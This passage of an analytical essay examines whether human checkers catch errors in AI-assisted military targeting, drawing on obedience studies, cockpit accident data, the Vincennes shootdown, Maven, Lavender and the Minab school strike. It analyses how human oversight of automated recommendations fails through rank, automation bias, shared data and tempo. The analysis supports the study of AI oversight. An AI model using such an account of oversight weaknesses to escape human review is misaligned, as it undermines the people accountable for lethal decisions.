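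This reasoning uses invented numbers, and no published experiment seems to vary rank and AI advice together. Such an experiment would give soldiers right and wrong advice from an AI and have a superior endorse it for half of them. The nine-country aircraft study compared an AI with a human analyst, but the analyst was a teammate, not a superior. The evidence has to come from separate studies of deference to rank and deference to machines, and from accidents.

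### Obedience to people and to a robot

In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter at Yale told 40 men to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks. Twenty-six of them continued to the maximum of 450 volts, though the shocks were in fact fake. In a later variation, the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and only about one participant in five went to the end. In another, two experimenters disagreed in front of the participant about whether to continue. None of the 20 participants went to the end, and nearly all stopped at the moment of the disagreement. Visible disagreement among those in charge seems to make it much easier for the person below to stop, and a subordinate does not have that help when his commander and the system agree.

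Many of Milgram's participants later said they had suspected that the shocks were fake. His experiments also tested whether people would do something plainly cruel, while oversight usually depends on noticing that something is wrong. A hospital experiment by Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) came closer to testing that. An unknown doctor telephoned 22 nurses on duty and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to do it before the researchers intervened. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the idea in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew and with colleagues they could consult, and only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. The doctor's rank was much the same in both studies, so knowing the drug and being able to consult colleagues probably made the difference.

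A robot can have some authority too. Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba (2013) asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, in ever larger batches, and told them they could stop whenever they liked. When participants protested, either a man in a lab coat or a small humanoid robot urged them to go on. After 80 minutes, 86% of those with the man were still working, compared with 46% of those with the robot. The groups were tiny and the work was harmless, so the exact gap means little. The robot also gave the orders itself, whereas a decision-support system makes recommendations and a human superior gives the orders. A machine's authority probably adds to a superior's, but none of these experiments shows by how much.

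### Unchallenged errors in the cockpit

The best measured evidence on rank comes from airliners, where the first officer is supposed to monitor the captain and speak up. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates crashes, examined 37 serious airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. Its *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) counts 302 errors in them. Seventy were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's error, and 31 of the 37 accidents involved at least one such failure. In 53 of the 70, investigators had named the error that nobody caught as a cause of the accident. In one case, the captain did not work out how long his remaining fuel would last, and the first officer did not voice his worry soon enough.

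Crews let some kinds of error pass far more often than others. The shares below come from dividing the study's two counts.

| Type of error | Errors made | Unchallenged | Share unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural (such as skipping a checklist item) | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Tactical decision (such as continuing a bad approach) | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Situational awareness | 19 | 13 | 68% |

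The NTSB suggests that rank helps explain why decision errors go unchallenged. A first officer can point out that the captain has forgotten to switch on a transponder without starting an argument, but telling him to abandon a landing questions his judgment, and perhaps his authority. The first officer also has to decide when to speak. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decision errors were failures to act, and in such cases it is easy to wait a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will act.

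But situational awareness has the worst figure in the table, and rank is a less natural explanation there. If the captain has lost track of where the plane is, the first officer may well have lost track too. The investigators could not tell from the records whether a crew member had missed an error or had noticed it and kept quiet.

The totals also do not show that junior crew members are worse at challenging. First officers accounted for 54 of the 70 failures, captains for 10 and flight engineers for 6, but the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, so the first officer was usually the one monitoring. Relative to the number of accidents in which each was the monitor, captains and first officers failed at a similar rate, roughly one and a half to two times per accident.

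The 80% figure is more suggestive, because captains and first officers normally take turns and captains fly about half of ordinary flights. Captains may take over when conditions look difficult, which would explain some of the excess. But the captain was also flying in 13 of the 15 accidents where the investigators thought this sort of bias least likely. Perhaps flights are riskier when the junior pilot is the one who has to object. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the pattern, and its sample includes only accidents, so it leaves out flights where a first officer spoke up, the captain listened and an accident was avoided.

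First officers may have found it harder to speak up because they were new to the job or barely knew the captain. More than half were in their first year in the job, and in 11 of the 15 accidents with usable records, the two pilots were on their first day of flying together. Military staffs that rotate people through a targeting cell could have the same trouble. But none of the planes had the most automated cockpits of the time, so the study measures deference to captains in settings where machines played little part.

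### What crew resource management changed

Airlines responded to accidents like these with crew resource management, which trains crews to use everyone's knowledge and to speak up regardless of rank. Juniors practise asking questions, recommending a course of action and insisting on it, while captains practise listening to them. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's 1993 guidance, a full programme begins in the classroom and continues in simulators, where whole crews train together and then watch themselves on video. It also relies on instructors and managers to reinforce the lessons on ordinary flights.

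The training changes what people think and how they behave in simulators. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations in 2001 and found that trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but they could not establish whether it made flying safer. Even a large effect would be hard to isolate, because crashes are very rare and many other things improved over the same decades.

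The gains can also fade. According to the federal guidance that the NTSB quotes, attitudes tend to revert if nobody follows up the first course. The problem persisted after the training began. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, looked at 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and found about 15 in which pilots had not applied the principles correctly. Robert Sumwalt's later talk, *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking: The Problem that Never Went Away*, still relied on the figure of 31 accidents out of 37, so it is better evidence of continuing concern among safety specialists than of how often crews now fail.

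In its 1994 study, the NTSB suggested having the flying pilot make a deliberate mistake during simulator sessions, because a pilot who flies well gives his colleague nothing to challenge. An army could copy this proposal almost unchanged. The investigators thought the practice was worth the risk, though some trainers might worry that it would teach bad habits.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the U.S. cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the crew's memories with tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat computer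 system.

The tapes show an aircraft that climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. Its transponder gave one reply, code 6760 in Mode III. Civilian aircraft use Mode III, but military aircraft can too, and Iranian ones had. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

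Aegis had accurate data that fitted an airliner, but somebody still had to conclude that the aircraft was one. The study of West Point cadets repeats a common error in saying that the system correctly identified an airliner. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that leaks from the inquiry blamed the crew instead of the equipment, and people retelling the story can easily mistake accurate data for a correct identification.

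The large screen in front of the captain labelled the plane an F-14 fighter because a crew member had entered that label. The identification supervisor had selected the plane on his console as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds he left a separate receiver pointed at the airport behind it. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague entered the label. From then on, the screen showed the crew their own mistake. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the airline schedule, and the sailor found no matching flight. The room was dark, the airport and Dubai were in different time zones, and Flight 655 was late.

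About three minutes before the launch, one officer noticed that the plane was slowly climbing. He jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers and Rogers's chief air defence adviser that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. The published findings, which have many deletions, record no further reply. The officer raised his doubt with the right people, but it never became a full challenge because nobody answered it before the ship fired.

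People on another ship also had doubts. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and had just come under Rogers's tactical command. Two of her crew took the plane for a civilian flight and recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember being told. Her captain judged that the plane was no threat, partly because of how far from his ship it would pass, and turned his attention to another aircraft. The findings do not record anyone on the Sides passing these doubts to the crew of the Vincennes.

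The most damaging reports came from a junior crew member, so what happened cannot be explained only by juniors staying silent because of rank. In the last minute, the crew member who passed on tracking information repeatedly announced that the plane was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown it climbing. The air-defence adviser, who was far senior to him, passed the report to Rogers without looking at the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser said afterwards. Fogarty concluded that the man making the reports had taken on a leading role because he saw the officer coordinating air defence as weak and inexperienced.

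Whether a report was accepted depended on how well it fitted the idea of an attacking fighter, not on who made it. Navy medical specialists called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect. Three other crew members also believed the plane was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently. Rogers had no easy way to know whether the four reports were separate observations or repetitions of one.

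When the plane was 20 miles away, Rogers's adviser asked to engage, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he would expect from a fighter. He was also directing a gun battle, and he had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether a check would have changed the outcome. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data system alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because without the F-14 label the plane would still have been an unidentified aircraft, assumed hostile, flying towards a ship in combat. He may be right about the altitude alone, but the steady climb, the civilian code and an officer's suggestion that the plane was an airliner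 would all have indicated a civilian flight, and nobody considered them together.

### A complaint about a strike in Syria

A challenge through official channels can take years, whereas the officer on the Vincennes had minutes. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who pressed his chain of command to investigate a deadly American airstrike in Syria in 2019. Dave Philipps and Eric Schmitt told his story in *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians in Syria* (*New York Times*, 2021).

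Korsak was a military lawyer at the air operations centre in Qatar when American aircraft bombed a crowd near the town of Baghuz. He told the air crews' unit to preserve the video and reported a possible war crime to his superiors. When they did not open the investigation he wanted, he went to the Pentagon's inspector general. In 2021 he wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee and said he was risking retaliation by writing. After the article appeared, the defense secretary ordered a new review. The review criticised how the military had handled the earlier reports but found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon disciplined no one.

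There is no sign that AI played a part in that strike, but the case is useful because Korsak was about as well placed to complain as a subordinate can be. He had legal training, knew about the video while it still existed, and outranked most of the people who work at screens. Getting a full review still took more than two years and newspaper coverage. An analyst who suspects that a model has mislabelled a building would be in a much weaker position. A formal complaint is also usually read too late to stop a strike. However, Korsak's experience may be worse than is typical, because cases that superiors settle quickly seldom reach the press.

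### Command climate and training

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, thinks the institution is the main problem. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes software that filters out alternative targets and shows a commander only the "best" one. Talbert argues that whether anyone asks for the alternatives depends on what the organisation rewards, and that a well-designed interface will not protect the commander's judgment if the organisation rewards speed and punishes hesitation. He regards "The AI already checked that" as one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

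Talbert writes that evaluation criteria, command climate and career risk shape behaviour "as powerfully as software design". People sometimes go further and hold that command climate matters more than software. Talbert argues from experience and offers no data comparing the two. A proper test would give the same software to units with different commanders, or different software to units with similar commanders.

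Aviation offers some indirect support. The NTSB cites the view that a captain's personality and style strongly influence whether a first officer asks questions, even though first officers see much the same instruments regardless of who the captain is.

Performance measures can also discourage challenges without anyone giving an order. Task & Purpose reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that US forces used AI to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. If a unit judges itself by such a count, a correct objection lowers its score as much as a mistaken one, because the count does not include strikes that were rightly prevented.

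Groupthink adds to the pressure. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in the 1970s to describe how members of a group suppress their doubts to stay in agreement. A leader who announces his opinion early makes groupthink worse. An AI could help by suggesting an alternative that no junior officer wants to be the first to mention. It could also make groupthink worse by giving the leader's opinion apparently neutral support and giving everyone the same summary to agree with. One remedy is to assign someone to argue against the recommendation, which makes dissent less risky for that person, though colleagues may learn to discount objections from someone whose job is to make them.

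Against Talbert's view, training can improve judgment directly, as it may have done for the West Point cadets, but someone with good judgment may still not speak up. The operator at the start of this section could correctly put the chance of a mistake at 40% and still say nothing, because he would need to put it at 50% before contradicting his commander. Training him to judge AI better improves his estimate of *p*, but only his superiors can lower *C*. The cadets did not face this problem, because no colonel had endorsed the advice they rejected.

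An army could run a fairly inexpensive exercise to find out why subordinates don't challenge a machine's output. A commander would endorse several recommendations that the organisers know to be wrong. Afterwards, the organisers would privately ask each subordinate what he had believed at the time and compare his answer with what he had said aloud. If most subordinates never doubted the recommendations, they need better training or information. If they had doubts but kept quiet, the commander needs to change how he treats objections.

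## Can one supervisor catch the errors that subordinates let through?

When a subordinate doubts a recommendation but keeps quiet, someone higher up has to catch any error. The chance that someone does depends on how many people actually check each recommendation and whether they tend to miss the same things.

### A model of layered checks

Suppose a system makes *N* recommendations, of which a share *e* are wrong, and each checker catches a share *d* of the wrong ones he sees. One checker lets *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) errors through. Each further checker multiplies that number by (1 − *d*) if the checkers are independent, meaning that an error one person has missed is no harder than any other for the next person to catch.

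To illustrate with invented numbers, if 5% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, there are 50 errors. One checker who catches 30% of them lets 35 through. Three such checkers let through about 17 (50 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A supervisor working alone would have to catch about 66% of the errors to do as well, more than twice the rate of each checker.

If two of the three checkers have no power to object, 35 errors get through again. The same number get through if those two see only what the first checker sees and judge it as he does, because all three then catch the same 15 errors. The organisation chart would show three checks in all these cases.

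Extra checkers also lead to more wrong objections, because anyone who can object will sometimes object to a sound recommendation. The table assumes that each checker objects to 5% of the 950 sound recommendations.

| Independent checkers | Errors that get through | Mistaken objections | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48 | 24% |
| 2 | 25 | 93 | 22% |
| 3 | 17 | 135 | 20% |

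Adding a third checker catches about seven more errors but also adds 43 mistaken objections. If each objection takes ten minutes to settle, whether right or wrong, one checker creates about 10 hours of work and three create 28. An insurer could pay for those hours, but for an army the harm from the delay depends on what the target does in the meantime, since rockets from a real store may be fired before the objection is settled.

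### Why checkers miss the same errors

Engineers have long known that backups can fail together. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. The three systems protected the plane against separate faults, but not against one event that damaged them all.

Shared data can do the same to human checkers. Suppose that 25 of the 50 errors come from an out-of-date record, so nobody can detect them from the screen. A checker who still catches 15 errors therefore catches 60% of the other 25. One checker still lets 35 through, but three now let through about 27 instead of 17, and no number of checkers could reduce that below 25. In the warehouse case, the target officer, the legal adviser and the commander all relied on a file that rested partly on last year's records.

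A shared screen makes it more likely that a supervisor and subordinates will make the same mistakes. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, Maven's interfaces share one "live, synchronized view" of the battlefield. With the slower, separate systems that Maven replaced, two people could identify the same building from different evidence. But the combined view helps with checking, because an analyst can compare drone video with radar without leaving the map. Maven may therefore make each person better at finding errors while making their remaining mistakes more alike. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, but that variety gives little protection if software has merged the sources into one label before anyone looks.

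Checkers also rely on one another. The target officer forwards a doubtful file because a lawyer will read it, the lawyer assumes that the officer opened the video, and the commander trusts the file because both their names are on it. People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. In groups of three they made more than twice as many errors as they did alone. Loafing lowers *d* itself. If each of three checkers relaxes until he catches only 11% of the errors, together they let 35 through, as many as one attentive person would.

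### Do two people catch more than one?

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. It used the flight simulation and the fallible computer aid from the 1999 experiment. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

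The pairs did not do significantly better than the students who worked alone on either measure. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. If the two members of a pair had checked independently, each with the average participant's error rate, pairs would have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. With 48 pairs and 48 solo students, the researchers would probably have detected a difference that large, but they could have missed a small benefit.

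The multiplication problems may have kept co-pilots from looking at the instruments and catching more errors, but a legal adviser or target officer also has other work. The co-pilots failed to help even though the students were equals and none of them had to contradict a superior.

Training helped more than having a second person present. Participants who learned beforehand about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could check the aid. In the model, *d* rose from 36% to 57%, and a second, fully independent checker would have raised it to 59%. Ordering people to verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. The training did not reduce the number of events that people missed when the aid failed to announce them. It seems to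 have made people more suspicious of the aid's instructions without making them look for events it missed.

### More than a thousand targets in a day

The share of errors a supervisor catches also depends on how much time he has to check each decision. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. One person approving all of them without sleep would have had about 86 seconds for each.

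As with Ukraine's Avengers, many people can share the work, so we can't tell from that figure how long anyone spent on a target. If one person spent two hours on each target, the command would need about 83 people reviewing at any moment, or 250 across three eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could probably find.

Staff also do much of the review before the first strike. According to Defense One (2026), planners convert a database of targets into a war plan, and operations staff use that plan to write orders for air units. Planning and coordinating aircraft and crews takes 72 hours of lead time, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). A target hit in the first hour may have been in the database for years, and the place may have changed since anyone last looked at it, as the school building in Minab had.

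Neither the Minab strike nor the daily total establishes that Maven moves the process along faster than people can validate it. Defense One treats the strike as a sign of this and may be right, but a slow and careful review of old data could have produced the same mistake.

Advance planning also does not explain all of the tempo. Lyngaas quotes General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, as saying that his staff built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". The military calls a target dynamic when staff identify it or take it up too late for the normal planning cycle, so nobody has spent years vetting the strike. Lyngaas adds that with more data, more people were needed to review and approve targets, but does not say how many.

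A proper estimate of review time would divide the reviewers' total working hours by the number of targets they considered, including those they rejected. The public figures for Iran don't allow this calculation. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* cites one senior targeting officer's estimate that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. His estimate leaves out any work analysts did before a target reached him.

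A higher tempo lets more errors through even if nobody hurries. In the model, when a force goes from 100 recommendations a day to 1,000, with the same error rate and the same single checker, uncaught errors rise from 3.5 a day to 35. To keep them at 3.5, the checker would have to catch 93% of the errors instead of 30%, or the software would have to make errors a tenth as often.

### Twenty people in place of 2,000

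The best-known claim about Maven is that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the source of the claim, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff.

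The comparison is between an exercise and a war. Scarlet Dragon begins with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets, so a mistaken identification harms nobody and may be easier to overlook. "Performance" also seems to mean mainly efficiency, which is how Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the project's progress. Probasco gives no error rate for either cell. Kahn and colleagues later repeat the claim as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco reports a hundredfold difference in staff.

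Most of the 2,000 staff probably were not checking targets, which would mean the army lost far fewer than 1,980 checkers. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, told CSIS that before this technology people spent about 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. If that offhand figure held for all 2,000 staff, their analysis amounted to the full-time work of 60 people. Twenty people who only analysed would do a third as much, a much smaller loss than the drop from 2,000 staff to 20 suggests.

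However, people who only move data can also notice errors. Suppose ten of them handle each target, and each has a 3% chance of noticing an error. Together they would notice about 26% of the errors, nearly as many as the model's one dedicated checker. This could have helped only if a clerk who noticed an error could get someone to listen. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, so many people look at its map, but someone has to look closely at a wrong target to catch it.

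Replacing manual work with software may also prevent errors. Probasco describes the older process as full of inefficiencies and chances for mistakes, from collecting data to matching weapons with targets. In Skitka's simulations, students with the computer aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events despite their omissions, compared with about 84 for students without it. An army with a smaller staff could likewise make fewer mistakes overall but be worse at catching the mistakes its software makes.

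The army's ambitions would leave much less time for checking. Probasco reports that its leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 24 seconds from each of three checkers. Some bad targets are easy to dismiss, which would leave more time for other decisions. But the cell still couldn't handle all the objections. In the model, three checkers raise about 168 objections per 1,000 recommendations. At ten minutes each, those objections would take 28 hours of staff time every hour, and the cell has only 20. It would have to settle objections much faster, discourage people from making them, or slow down.

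### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public dispute about how long people spend approving AI-generated targets concerns Israel's war in Gaza. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used the Gospel to suggest buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers could raise the score. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and the Gospel generated 100 a day.

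The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the targeting software Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024, after speaking to six Israeli intelligence officers. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reprints his main claims. He wrote that early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. They did this even though they knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases.

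If this account is right, the content of the check mattered more than its length. Confirming that a target is male exposes an error when Lavender has marked a woman, but it clears every man whom Lavender has marked wrongly, however long the officer looks. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, gives the sources' figure of 37,000 men on the list. If the 10% error rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 were there by mistake, and this check would have caught none. (The list is not a count of strikes, and nobody has published how many of those men the IDF attacked.)

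The IDF rejected the account. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, which is hard to reconcile with the *Post*'s description of Lavender's scores. The IDF said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. That may be true, but it doesn't show that analysts did so. Elliott notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

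The *Post*'s article is also the source Kahn and colleagues cite for their doubts about the seconds-long reviews, but it supports those doubts only in part. It reports that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours, which suggests that 20 seconds was not the general rule. But it also reports that soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all, and that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. One person told the *Post* that officers first cut the checking in half and "then they sometimes cut all the work".

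Practice most likely varied a great deal between units and from week to week. Both investigations depend heavily on unnamed insiders, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. Elliott similarly suggests that the accounts differ because the IDF describes how its tools should work, while Abraham's sources describe how people used them under pressure.

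Elliott's evidence about pressure is weaker than he suggests. The Israeli air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in about the first 100 hours, or about 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at any time, and he finds diligent review at that pace implausible. But ten lawyers dividing 36 targets an hour would have almost 17 minutes for each, which is short for a difficult case but possibly enough for a known rocket site. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replies beneath the article that not every file needs a lawyer. He also says that several times in thousands of reviews he raised a concern that averted civilian deaths, so he thinks the check is valuable when there is time for it.

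Cox and Elliott also disagree about whether checkers should work separately. Elliott wants a firewall between the intelligence staff who find targets and the operations staff who choose how to strike them, and he worries about Fire Factory, an Israeli tool that appears to merge the two stages. Cox replies that the two staffs work closely together for good reason, and that separating them would increase the danger to civilians. Both are partly right under the model, because separation makes people's mistakes more independent, while cooperation gives each person more facts and so may raise *d*. A force could get some of both benefits by having each staff record its own judgment before they confer.

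Staff shortages alone do not explain a 20-second review. The *Post* reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre. Together, they could review 37,000 names in about 40 minutes at 20 seconds a name, or in about ten days of 12-hour shifts at an hour a name. Their other work, including the Gospel's targets, would have made the reviews take longer, perhaps by several weeks. But where officers did approve people in seconds, commanders had chosen speed over a slower campaign with longer reviews.

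The change in corroboration rules may have mattered more than the short review time. The *Post*'s sources say that analysts originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and that the IDF reduced this to one when the war began. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong and that each piece of intelligence independently exposes 60% of the errors. Two pieces would leave 16 errors undetected, and one would leave 40. A supervisor who approves the results would have to become much better at spotting errors to make up for the missing piece, with less evidence than before.

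Junior analysts also had fewer ways to warn a supervisor. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence division that championed these tools, had long allowed low-level analysts to bypass their bosses and alert senior commanders directly. Two former senior leaders told the *Post* that the emphasis on technology eroded this practice. They connect the change to the surprise attack of 7 October 2023. Before the attack, an analyst who had found Hamas's battle plans could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The reorganisation removed several leaders whom colleagues regarded as resistant to AI, so some of its critics may have personal grievances.

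Senior commanders' daily reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew which findings came from an algorithm. A commander who read two reports about the same man therefore could not tell whether two sources agreed or both reports came from the same algorithm.

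## What happens when the people below lack the information to object?

Rank and workload keep people quiet only if they have something to object to. In two American cases from 2026, most of the people who handled a false claim had no obvious sign that it was false. US missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, that military records listed as a naval facility. A few weeks or months later, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Nearly everything known about what happened inside the military comes from anonymous officials, so it is less certain than the facts outsiders can check.

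### How a school stayed on the target list

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Amnesty International counts 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media give a higher figure. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. According to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, an independent weapons inspector thought fragments from the site came from Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to have. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a preliminary US military inquiry found the United States responsible.

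The school building used to belong to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. This is the best-supported part of the account because such images are sold commercially.

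Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) partly supports him, since it places the school in the same walled compound as a Guard base. But United Nations investigators concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact". If they are right, the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, and the mistake was in the record of what it was.

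The following account relies on unnamed sources. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, describes an intelligence analyst who noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a remark in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached a commander. The *New York Times* had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Staff later reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. It is not known whether they missed the school or noticed it and had no better way to report it.

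The analyst had noticed the error and raised it, which is as much as most subordinates can do on their own authority. But nobody in the system had a duty to answer the remark, so it never became a challenge.

Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake either. According to the *New York Times*, targeting staff were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. But by early 2019, seven years before the strike, the school already had its own walls, entrance and pitch. If the staff's images were about as sharp as the commercial ones, anyone looking for signs of children could probably have found some. However, the label identifying the building as a naval facility was older than the imagery, and someone who has just read such a label has little reason to look for those signs.

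The targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter changes by hand. In 2020 the GAO described its deficiencies as long-standing. Its replacement, MARS, is years late. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. This makes the no-strike list a weaker safeguard, because if MIDB records a school as a base, the error that puts the school on the target list will probably also keep it off the no-strike list.

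Correcting such records takes a long time. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there.

### What staff expected Maven to notice

Staff fed the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets. The fullest account of this stage, a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They said preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and Maven cut much of this work to minutes. The site became a recommended target for the first day. The New Indian Express, retelling the investigation, adds that confidence in the military label stayed high as the target passed through human reviews.

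Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. Palantir's account of its obligations and the officials' account of what the staff believed can therefore both be correct.

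A mistaken belief of this kind changes what people think they need to check. Say that one target record in ten is badly out of date, and that staff think the software flags 80% of such records and never flags a good one. They would then put the chance that an unflagged record is out of date at

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

If the software does not look for old records, the chance is still 10%. In a list of 1,000 unflagged targets, staff would expect about 22 bad records when there would be 100. The students in the flight simulator made a similar mistake when they missed readings on their gauges because the computer aid had not announced them.

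CNN's July reporting makes it harder to attribute the Minab school strike to a lack of information alone. According to CNN, as relayed by Straight Arrow News, the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the school strike.

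Both accounts could be true. The warnings may have been in the databases but not on the screens that most staff used, or they may have been so common that people stopped paying attention. But the accounts differ on who was at fault. In Bloomberg's, staff trusted the software too much, while in CNN's, commanders knew that some records were old and went ahead. The sources may have their own reasons for preferring one version, and outsiders cannot check either against the documents. Even if CNN is right, a warning about an old record would have given a commander a reason to check what the building was, but would not have told him it was a school.

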